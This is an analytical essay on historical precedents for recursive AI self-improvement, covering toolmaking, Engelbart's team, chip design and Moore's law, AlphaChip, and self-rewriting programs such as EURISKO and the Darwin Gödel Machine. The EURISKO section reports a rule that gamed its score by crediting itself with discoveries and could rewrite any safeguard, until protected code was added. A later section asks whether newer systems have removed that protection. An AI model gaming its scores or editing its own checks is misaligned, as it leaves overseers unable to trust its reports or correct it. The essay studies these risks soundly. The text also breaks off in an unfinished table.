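Patenting rose 35-fold in about three decades, from an average of 0.7 patents a year between 1836 and 1846. In the next five decades it rose less than fourfold, although the number of machinists grew fifteenfold. The year 1870 may have been unusual, but even measured from 1890, the number of patents per machinist fell by more than half.

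Patents are a poor measure of progress, since a trivial patent counts as much as one for Brown's milling machine. Most machinists operated machines and invented nothing, and inventors may have moved from lathes to newer types of machine. So the table can't prove that improvement became harder. But if better tools had strongly accelerated the invention of even better ones, invention per person should have risen as the tools improved, and the table shows no sign of that. The growth that did occur came with far more people and customers.

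Growth in the wider economy sped up during the shift to industry, one of Hanson's three great transitions, and machine tools surely contributed. After that, better machine tools seem to have helped sustain industrial growth without continuing to accelerate it.

Low demand and weak components held the loop back, and every improvement had to wait for a person to think of it. Joseph Brown tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but gave up because too few people wanted them. Rosenberg links the growth of specialised machine builders after 1840 to the railways, which let them sell heavy machinery across the country instead of only nearby. At the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company, engineers found that their cutters gave out long before the machines reached full power, so a stronger machine was of little use until somebody designed a better cutter.

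### Engelbart's plan

In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed to work on that last limit. His paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* set out a plan to build computer tools that would help people think and solve problems together, including the problem of building better computer tools.

Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, divides an organisation's work into three levels, an idea he dates to 1962. Level A is the main job, such as treating patients in a hospital. Level B improves how people do that job, for example by introducing a better system of medical records. Level C improves how they find and make such improvements. For example, several hospitals might try different record systems and keep sharing what they learn. A is the object level, B is the meta level, and C is work on the meta level itself.

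Engelbart expected returns on level B to fall eventually, and argued that money spent on level C would earn "a kind of compound return". If level B makes the hospital 2 per cent more productive each year, the hospital will be 49 per cent more productive after twenty years. If work at level C raises the yearly gain to 3 per cent, the figure is 81 per cent. That is a large gain from a single improvement, but it raises the growth rate only once. The rate will keep rising only if level C keeps producing improvements of the same quality. Engelbart hoped to make this more likely by having his team use its own tools to build the next ones.

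Engelbart also had a reason to expect large effects from small changes. Nielsen (2015), in notes on the 1962 paper, explains that Engelbart saw human abilities as a hierarchy, in which complicated skills depend on simpler ones. Making a basic operation easier may therefore improve every skill that depends on it. Nielsen's example is a writing program that keeps research notes separate from the draft. Any writer could do this by hand, but few do it consistently, and the program makes the habit hard to avoid.

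In 1968, Engelbart's unusually inventive team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing, email and linked documents much like those of the web. If any small group could get far ahead of everyone else by using its tools to make better tools, this team seemed the most likely to do it.

### Why didn't his team pull ahead?

In *Friendly Teams*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson considered this question using the example of Engelbart's team, which lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson noted that the team's tools didn't seem to have made it extraordinarily productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that seeing software from the future would have helped much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that build up among a large community of makers and users. This was partly why he doubted that a small team of AIs could do better.

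Yudkowsky answered that the tools hardly helped with the mental work that mattered most. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen beats retyping a page. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of writing was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent, because the software couldn't help with finding good ideas and good sentences. Inventing new software depends even more on that hidden mental work. The mouse could make its users faster at many tasks without making them much better at inventing the next such tool, so the multiplication factor (k) was far below 1, as it was for the compiler that optimised its own code.

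He added that a small team makes very little of the technology it uses. If it makes 1 per cent and becomes 50 per cent better at making it, its total progress rises by only half a per cent. The other 99 per cent comes from outside, and everyone else gets it too. Yudkowsky thought an AI could be different because it might do more and more of the outside world's intellectual work itself.

These explanations overlap more than the debate suggests. Hanson's thousands of small insights make up much of Yudkowsky's other 99 per cent, though Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrations, not estimates. They disagree about whether an AI could produce those insights by itself, and the example of Engelbart's team can't settle that. Nor is it a clean test of the team's original plan, because the money ran out and nobody seems to have measured how much the tools sped up the team's own work.

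Some readers objected that the plan had succeeded on a larger scale. One pointed out that nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without using the previous generation of chips, and suggested that civilisation as a whole was already going through the explosion. Bresnahan (2019) supports part of this in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*. He applies Rosenberg's analysis of machine tools to computing and notes that the main customers in some computing markets are technologists. Their purchases can feed back into new technology more directly than a bicycle maker's purchases of machine tools.

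Yudkowsky agreed that computer mice took over the world, but said they did so in a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth. He wanted to reserve "foom" for things that go very fast relative to the observer. A reader replied that, by this standard, an explosion would always seem a dozen doublings away to the people taking part in it. That is a fair objection to his use of the word, but whether computing was an explosion or just a fast-growing industry makes little difference to the original question, because millions of people drove its growth and no small group left the others behind.

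Engelbart did not think the industry had carried out his plan. In 2003 he praised fifty years of "truly tremendous progress" but argued that the largest benefit, groups of people solving hard problems together, had hardly begun to appear. He worked with disaster-response organisations that had powerful computers but still struggled to share information with one another. He blamed markets for rewarding better versions of existing products, and designers for refusing to build anything that took effort to learn. If everyone had judged vehicles by how easy they were for a beginner, he said, we would all be riding tricycles. Inventors may be inclined to blame the market, but his account does suggest that much of the industry's effort went into levels A and B, and much less into C.

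### The inventor outside the loop

In Maudslay's workshop, precise plates and micrometers helped engineers find faults in new machines, and in Engelbart's laboratory, the team used its own programs to write new ones. In both places, better tools improved part of the process of making further improvements. This makes toolmaking a closer precedent for recursive self-improvement than a recipe that gets better while the baker's methods stay the same.

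The human mind stayed the same while the tools improved. The workshops did produce better mechanics, and Nasmyth thought that working with true surfaces taught Maudslay's men to value good work. But each apprentice had to learn the trade from the beginning, and no machine tool could directly improve his judgement. Whitworth's planing machine cut the labour of making a flat surface more than a hundredfold, but people probably took about as long as before to think of a better planing machine.

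The length of an improvement cycle depended on the job. A fitter could work through the three plates several times in one piece of work, while Maudslay needed about three years to get from his first screw-cutting lathe to a much better one. Improvements took decades to spread from guns to sewing machines to bicycles. The record does not show these longer cycles getting steadily shorter, and growth did not keep accelerating without more people, customers and money from outside.

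The history of toolmaking is weak evidence that AI progress must stay gradual, because the slow part of making better tools was the inventor's work, which AI developers are trying to automate.

The three plates show that a maker with a good test can produce something more accurate than anything it started with. There is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also hold for AI models. But the twisted plates are a warning for any developer who relies on AI systems to check each other's work. Systems with the same fault may agree perfectly until somebody thinks of a test that exposes it, as giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the twist.

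## What happened when computers were used to design computer chips?

The slow part of toolmaking was the inventor's thinking, which lathes couldn't help with but computers partly can. Designing a chip takes a lot of calculation and checking, and engineers have been handing that work to software since the 1970s. The software runs on chips, so faster chips let it handle larger designs, and those designs become the next generation of faster chips. This loop is probably the closest thing in ordinary technology to recursive self-improvement.

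### From drawings to programs

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires that join them. A factory builds the chip in layers, following a pattern for each one. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its engineers drew the patterns by hand. At ten minutes a transistor, one person could draw a chip of that size in about ten weeks, but a chip with a billion transistors would take more than 80,000 years.

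In 1980 the engineers Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, that made chip design much easier to learn. Until then, each factory had its own long list of rules about how narrow a wire could be and how close it could run to the next one. Mead and Conway offered a short set of rules that gave every distance as a multiple of a single length, λ. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide, or 6 microns if λ was 2 microns. When the factory improved and λ fell to 1 micron, an engineer could in principle send it the same drawing at half the size, and four times as many transistors would fit in the same area. The rules were simple enough for a program to check, and university students were soon designing chips that worked.

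Logic synthesis, which spread through the industry from the late 1980s, eliminated most of the work of drawing circuits. An engineer describes what a circuit should do in something like a programming language, and software works out an arrangement of switches that does it. Other programs determine where to put the switches and how to wire them together.

Even so, chips grew faster than the tools improved. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, estimated that the number of transistors available on a chip was rising by 58% a year, while the number one designer could handle was rising by 21%. At those rates, a chip that used all the available transistors would need about 14 times as many designers after ten years. Companies closed part of the gap by reusing existing blocks and by filling more of each chip with memory, which repeats one small circuit millions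 of times.

Chip companies also hired more people. In 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, a Chinese news article about AI chip design, the former Intel executive Sunil Shenoy recalls that a chip took one or two engineers when he started forty years ago, and says that it now takes years and a huge team despite better tools. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, designing a chip for a recent 5-nanometre manufacturing process takes 18 to 36 months and costs $450–500 million, roughly 50–70% of it for human labour. Sequoia invests in a company that hopes to cut those costs, so it has a reason to emphasize them.

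If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, Sequoia's figures imply that each chip takes between 900 and 1,400 years of human work. A chip of this kind might have 20 billion transistors, which is at least 14 million per engineer per year. The engineer drawing by hand would manage 12,000 a year. Design software has made each engineer more than a thousand times as productive, but designing a chip still takes far more people than it used to.

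### What did it cost to keep Moore's law going?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held steady for more than four decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined how much research each doubling required.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the amount of research behind it. Density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. To measure research, the paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides the total by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Density grew no faster at the end of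 that period than at the beginning, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

Bloom and colleagues also tried narrower and broader ways of counting research, because it is hard to tell how much of a large company's research concerns chip density. Research productivity fell 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide count and 26-fold on the broadest. It fell 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and could use what everyone else discovered.

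These figures give a rough value for the feedback elasticity (e), the exponent that determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Bloom and colleagues assume that research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is chip density. Productivity fell by about 7% a year while density rose by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. The speed of improvement is productivity times density times research effort, so with constant effort it is proportional to A^(1 − β), and e is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The narrowest and broadest counts give 0.86 and 0.78. All three values are below 1, so the loop could not have accelerated without more research effort.

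An elasticity of 0.8 means that progress would have slowed a lot without the extra researchers. The same equation implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of about 3 million-fold. By the end, it would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two.

Faster computers may have been essential to progress in chip design even though the feedback loop was too weak to speed it up. The 0.8 is a net figure that combines everything that made further progress easier, including better design software, with everything that made it harder, such as the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors. If, for illustration, better computers contributed 0.5 of the 0.8, then without them e would have been 0.3, and the same 18-fold growth in research would have raised density only a few hundredfold. Engineers drawing by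 hand would probably have got stuck before reaching that point.

One could also reasonably object to calling this falling productivity at all. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat exponential growth as normal, since doubling the density of a modern chip adds tens of millions of times as much density as a doubling did in the early 1970s. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, each unit of research in 2014 added over 150,000 times as much density as in 1971, although the percentage gain was smaller. "Ideas are getting harder to find" is a strange description of that record, which is what we should expect whenever e lies between 0 and 1. This objection doesn't change the elasticity itself.

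The growing research budget also came partly from the industry itself, because better chips sold in huge numbers and the sales paid for more research. Bloom and colleagues think demand rose so quickly that it was worth paying for research even as each percentage gain became more expensive. The chip industry therefore had an economic loop as well as a technical one, and the two together produced roughly steady exponential growth. But expanding research still meant hiring more engineers, whom the industry's products couldn't create.

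### Is a chip company already a superintelligence?

The novelist Ramez Naam points out in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that corporations already have far more than human intelligence, and that some of them work on increasing it. His favourite example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then ran better software for designing the next ones. Naam argues that if superhuman intelligence working on its own improvement were enough for an intelligence explosion, Intel should have produced one. Instead, it delivered Moore's law, with a doubling time that stayed about the same.

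Naam explains why with some arithmetic. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. With twice the team's ability, the AI can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41%. The next gain is only 19%, the one after that 9%, and so on. Together the gains multiply to 2^(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...) = 2, so intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

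This calculation assumes that each generation has the same resources and has to solve the whole design problem again. But chip designers start from the last chip and what the industry learned while making it. If Naam's arithmetic applied to Intel, chips would have stopped improving after a few generations. His own example is better evidence for steady growth than for the diminishing gains he calculates.

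The Intel example is harder to answer. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) offered what he called a slight rebuttal of Naam, but first compared the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, because it depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Yudkowsky had already given a good reply to the Intel example in 2013, before Naam's post. He argued that people can't use the gains from inventions such as computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Intel's chips became millions of times denser, but its engineers thought no faster because they didn't run on those chips. An AI does run on chips, so it could benefit directly from a faster one.

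Sequoia's estimate supports this reply. If people still account for most of the cost of designing a chip after decades of automation, then the part of the loop that did not improve was also the most expensive part. Naam is right that intelligence and feedback are not enough for an explosion. But Intel's designers never got faster themselves, so its history doesn't show what happens when designers do.

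### AlphaChip and its critics

Since about 2020, researchers have tried to automate some of the designers' judgement with machine learning. The best-known attempt concerns macro placement, the step in which designers position a chip's large blocks, or macros, many of them memory, before software fits in the smaller parts. A good arrangement keeps the wires short and uncrowded, which saves power and lets signals arrive on time. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced Google's method and compared its layouts with those that a professional design team had refined over several weeks, using feedback from commercial software.

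The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, appeared in *Nature* in 2021. It uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns by trial and error from a score. AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. After placing the last one, it receives a score based on estimates of wire length, density and congestion, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Because the score comes only at the end, the program needs a great many attempts to learn, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also notes. The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours and matched or beat human experts on all the key measures.

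Google used AlphaChip, an AI system, to design part of its TPUs, the chips it builds to run AI.

Other researchers doubted the results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method and reported in a conference paper that older techniques often did better. They built on that work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had worked on a critical study inside Google, alleged in a 2024 analysis that the research was irreproducible, that results were reported selectively and that test data had probably leaked into training.

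Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, deny any misconduct and say Markov offered no evidence of it. They also complain that he did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two critical studies he relied on, or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* had reviewed their original paper again after complaints and upheld it, publishing an addendum in September 2024.

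Their technical reply to Cheng's first study is stronger than the argument about motives. Cheng's team had not let AlphaChip practise on other chips first, although Google considers the ability to learn from such practice the method's main advantage. On one processor design, a practised version took 6 hours to reach a quality that an unpractised one needed 48 hours to approach. The team had also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early, and tested the method on older manufacturing processes than those it was built for.

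Cheng and colleagues then repeated the study with most of these faults corrected. They used Google's own pre-trained model, added designs for a 7-nanometre process, doubled the recommended length of training and ran 256 collecting programs. They also improved the main rival, simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. The results for one large processor design are below. The timing column adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, so lower is better in every column.

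| Method | Wire length (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | none (under 12 hours of work) |

AlphaChip compared poorly on this design, but its full results are more mixed. Its layouts had better timing than simulated annealing's in six of nine tests, while annealing's had shorter wires in seven. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six tests with large designs. In one case, practice on other chips let AlphaChip handle a design with 532 macros that it couldn't learn from scratch, though annealing still produced a better layout.

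Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's score poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Among layouts that already scored well, better scores went with somewhat shorter wires, but the score's rank correlations with the two timing measures were only 0.05 and 0.09. A program that improves such a score may be making no progress on what its users want.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is its own use of it. It sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to the factory in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, and that Google wouldn't risk a multibillion-dollar product to support a research paper. They also report a blind internal comparison from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. But Google has not released all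 the data and code, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* results by November 2025. AlphaChip probably produces layouts good enough for demanding chips, but the claim that it is better than the alternatives has held up much less well in public tests.

Even by Google's account, AlphaChip would have shortened the improvement loop only slightly, because saving four weeks on an 18-month project speeds it up by about 5%. AlphaChip is also a specialised program that places blocks, so a better TPU lets it run faster but does not enable it to find new ways to design one.

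### Joining chip design to AI development

Newer systems automate much more of the work. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence to build a loop in which better chips produce better AI, which in turn produces better chips. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026) reported that the company had raised $335 million and quoted Goldie as saying, "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us." Ricursive has since trained its own language model to power its design platform and released a general-purpose version, described in the company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*.

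Two established companies, Cadence and Siemens, also announced AI agents for design and checking in February 2026, according to *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). Another young company, Cognichip, claims to cut design times from months to days, Tom's Hardware reports in *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced and checked the design in under two weeks and also wrote the low-level software. So far Redwood runs on an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, so nobody had to manufacture anything new. From measurements on the FPGA, the company projects that a manufactured version would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia AI computer made with the same process.

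Redwood is also a small example of the whole loop. 华尔街见闻 reports that an AI model running on Redwood found ways to improve the timing of Redwood's circuits and the software that runs on them. When people change the specification, the system can rebuild and recheck most of the design within 48 hours. Work on the complete chip takes longer because it has to wait for conventional design software to finish running.

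A second project, reported in November 2026, went further by having AI agents devise a new kind of processor, called Frostbite. People still decided what it should be good at by choosing 25 test programs, ten of which the agents could use to tune the design, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). In tests before manufacture, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor. On the 15 programs that the agents hadn't used for tuning, it did 3.83 times as much, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). If 4.59 is the average for all 25, the lead on the ten tuning programs was about sixfold. Some of the gain was therefore specific to the tuning programs, but most of it carried over to the others.

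In Intel's loop, software did the calculation and people supplied the ideas. If AI agents can take a specification to a working design in two weeks, some of the human work that stayed slow for fifty years can now be done quickly. However, Redwood and Frostbite are far smaller projects than a leading AI chip, and a simulated processor or an FPGA avoids fabrication, the part of the cycle that design software can do least to shorten.

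### What better design software could not hurry

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes two hardware loops. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other, AI and robots build more chips. Design software belongs to the first, but a factory still has to produce every new design.

A factory takes around three months to make an advanced chip, because the silicon has to go through hundreds of steps in order. Some of the machines take far longer to develop. Researchers began working on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print fine patterns, in the 1980s, and factories first used it for mass production in about 2019. Software helped, for example by calculating how to distort a pattern so that it prints correctly, but engineers still had to build the light sources and mirrors and find out why they failed.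 Simulation catches most design errors, but some appear only in a finished chip, and correcting them can mean manufacturing the chip again.

Suppose designing a chip takes 24 months, and manufacturing and testing it take 6. If AI cuts the design time to two weeks, the cycle shrinks from 30 months to 6.5, nearly five times as fast. After that, even instant design would save only another two weeks. The first gain would be large, but the cycle couldn't keep shrinking unless manufacturing and testing also got faster.

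Chip design is a closer precedent for recursive self-improvement than toolmaking because computers do part of the intellectual work of designing their successors, so more computing power improves the design process itself. But the engineers' own minds did not improve, and chips still had to be physically made and tested. Growth did not accelerate, even with 18 times as much research. Transistor density took about two years to double in the 2000s, just as it had in the 1970s.

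Any AI that needs new chips will have to wait for the same factories to make them, so the steady pace of Moore's law is a reasonable guide to how fast AI hardware can improve. It is a much weaker guide to AI software, because developers can change software without manufacturing anything, and improving it may also improve the minds that design it.

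## How far have programs that rewrite themselves got?

A program that improves programs can also work on its own code, and could in principle improve itself within minutes. Self-rewriting programs are therefore the most direct precedent for recursive self-improvement, and researchers have been building them since the 1970s.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976 because his previous program, AM, had come to make few good discoveries. AM explored mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. It started from elementary set theory and got as far as arithmetic and prime numbers. But after about 200 discoveries, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It began defining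 concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that a program moving into new subjects would have to keep making new heuristics.

EURISKO therefore stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, so that rules could work on rules. Lenat gives an example in *EURISKO* (1983). One rule was to generalise anything that had often been useful. EURISKO used it on a second rule, which applied only when several conditions held, and produced a version that needed just one of them. This version applied more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, became permanent.

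A rule could even work on itself. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a rule for looking for specialised versions of any method that was sometimes useful and sometimes a waste of time. The rule was itself such a method, and applying it to itself produced a useful new rule.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design spaceship fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then fought about 10,000 simulated battles, changing its designs and drawing new rules from the results. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the American championship in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game.

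The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough the first time. By then, though, EURISKO had some general rules about designing fleets, such as choosing values that are nearly but not quite extreme, and its new fleet won again. This is a small but real example of feedback at the meta level, since what the program learned from its first design helped it to produce the next one faster. (The organisers said that if EURISKO won a third time, they would end the tournament, so Lenat retired it.)

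Lenat had a large part in these victories. He left EURISKO running overnight, and each morning he deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. EURISKO exploited loopholes more than it learned about naval warfare. Under the game's rules, for instance, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

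In circuit design, EURISKO worked on chips with several layers of components. Exhaustive searches found few useful designs. When Lenat's team let rules guide the search, a rule favouring symmetry almost immediately led to a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. The engineer James Gibbons made working copies in his laboratory in April 1982. EURISKO also produced a less practical design, a memory cell that would have been easiest to build on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist in it.

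EURISKO had much less success with its own code. Lenat let it modify its main control program, but every change it made there caused bugs. It did better with rules that he had split into pieces of about three lines, each with a known purpose. Even so, in about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which only 11 were valuable new rules.

One of EURISKO's new rules quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat's team couldn't see why until they watched it run. Whenever the program made a promising conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This cheating was hard to prevent because the rules could also change any safeguard Lenat wrote. He eventually kept the scores accurate by adding a protected meta level, a small amount of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

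### Why did EURISKO stall?

*When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) argues that people and programs learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. EURISKO knew about ten thousand things, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Lenat compared such programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. His remedy was Cyc, a project to enter tens of millions of pieces of everyday knowledge by hand so that the program could then learn the rest mostly by itself. He expected it to reach that point in about 1994, but its staff were still entering knowledge by hand long afterwards.

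Yudkowsky's explanation is that each of EURISKO's improvements led to fewer than one further improvement on average, so its multiplication factor (k) was below 1. Its changes were either blind or followed simple rules, and it lacked what he calls "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options in a search. He didn't think typing in facts, as Lenat did for Cyc, would supply this, and he considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's life.

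Both men thought EURISKO knew too little to choose its changes well, but they disagreed about what kind of knowledge it lacked. Today's language models provide a partial test, because they can write programs and have absorbed far more everyday knowledge than Lenat's staff could have typed in. If EURISKO stalled for lack of such knowledge, a self-rewriting program built on a language model should get much further.

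It would also help to know what EURISKO could do without Lenat, who kept its code private for decades. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in Stanford's archives in 2023, after Lenat's death. Another programmer has since got EURISKO running almost unchanged, so researchers can now try it without anyone pruning its rules each morning, as Lenat did.

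### A machine that has to prove its changes will help

EURISKO made many bad changes and detected most of them only afterwards. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed ruling out such changes in advance, with a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worth making.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for doing its job, a second program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the rewards it receives. Its utility, u, is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The proof searcher examines possible rewrites until it can prove a statement of this form about one of them:

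u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code)

The machine then makes the switch, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes the value of being able to find a better rewrite later if the machine keeps its current code. A rewrite that gave a quick gain but blocked a larger one would therefore fail the test. Schmidhuber proves that each change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its limited resources.

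This standard is very hard to meet. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some rewrites may therefore be useful even though the machine can never prove it. A real machine would also have to pass up any improvement whose proof was too long for it to find.

The practical problem is worse, because the benefit of most changes depends on the world outside the program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes software. The tool might help with some tasks and confuse the agent on others, depending partly on how its language model was trained. A proof that the tool would help would require axioms that accurately described the model and all its future work, and even a perfect theorem prover can't supply those axioms.

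### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and her colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent reads records of its attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to implement it. The new agent then attempts the tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of all the working agents so far.

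The system can choose any agent in the archive as the next parent. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but even a weak agent has some chance of being chosen, because an unpromising change sometimes makes a better one possible later.

After 80 rounds, performance rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and ways of managing long documents.

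To find out what had produced these gains, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, instead of the improved agents. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest agent. The full system beat both. The first comparison matters more here because it suggests that the new agents were better at making improvements as well as at ordinary programming.

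The rise from 20% to 50% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers deliberately started with a very simple agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in October 2024 Anthropic had reported a score of 49% for the same model, using its own agent, which also had just two tools. The two results come from somewhat different tests, but much of the gain may have been catching up with what people had already built.

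### Does a good agent have good descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. But the paper on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become.

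The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how its whole branch of the family tree performs. Suppose agent A solves 50 tasks out of 100 and its descendants average 45, while agent B solves 40 and its descendants average 55. A system that chose parents by their own scores would favour A, although B is the better ancestor. Similarly, the bacteria that eventually won in the long-term evolution experiment were behind at first. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method an approximation to the ideal behind the Gödel machine, which also evaluates a change by everything it might lead to.

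Researchers can't use the new measure to judge an agent until the agent has some descendants. The finding makes rising benchmark scores weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs that people give it rather than its own code. The user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes, AlphaEvolve scores the results, and the models base further suggestions on the best versions.

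One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was part of the software for training Gemini. It made this part 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thus sped up the training of the kind of model it runs on. The saving was also useful in itself, unlike a benchmark score.

This is a very weak improvement loop, though. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. If each new version of AlphaEvolve found another 1%, ten versions would save less than ten days. And faster training makes Gemini better at suggesting changes only if Google's researchers decide to use the saved computing power to train a better model.

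### Did the gains grow?

Where there are results for each round, the gains mostly shrink from one round to the next, as they did for MetaRSI-v1. In a 2026 paper, Jiang Zhang and colleagues find that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In one well-known method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, but the answers stop improving after a few rounds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer, but the paper introducing it describes self-accelerating progress only as a possibility. A benchmark is also a poor way to detect acceleration. An agent that already solves half the tasks can at most double its score, and if the remaining tasks are harder, its gains may shrink even while its ability to improve itself is growing. A more informative test would be to give an early agent and a late one the same starting program and computing budget, and see which improves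 the program more.

### Has any system removed the protected meta level?

Newer systems can change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents (2026) can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and their performance improved in more than one field. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also from 2026, the agents and the programs that score them evolve together in limited stages.

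All of these systems still keep something important fixed, as the table shows for six of the main designs.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its rules, its ways of describing concepts and, unsuccessfully, its control program | A small block of protected code; the simulators that tested its designs |
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Any of its software, once it has a proof | Its hardware |
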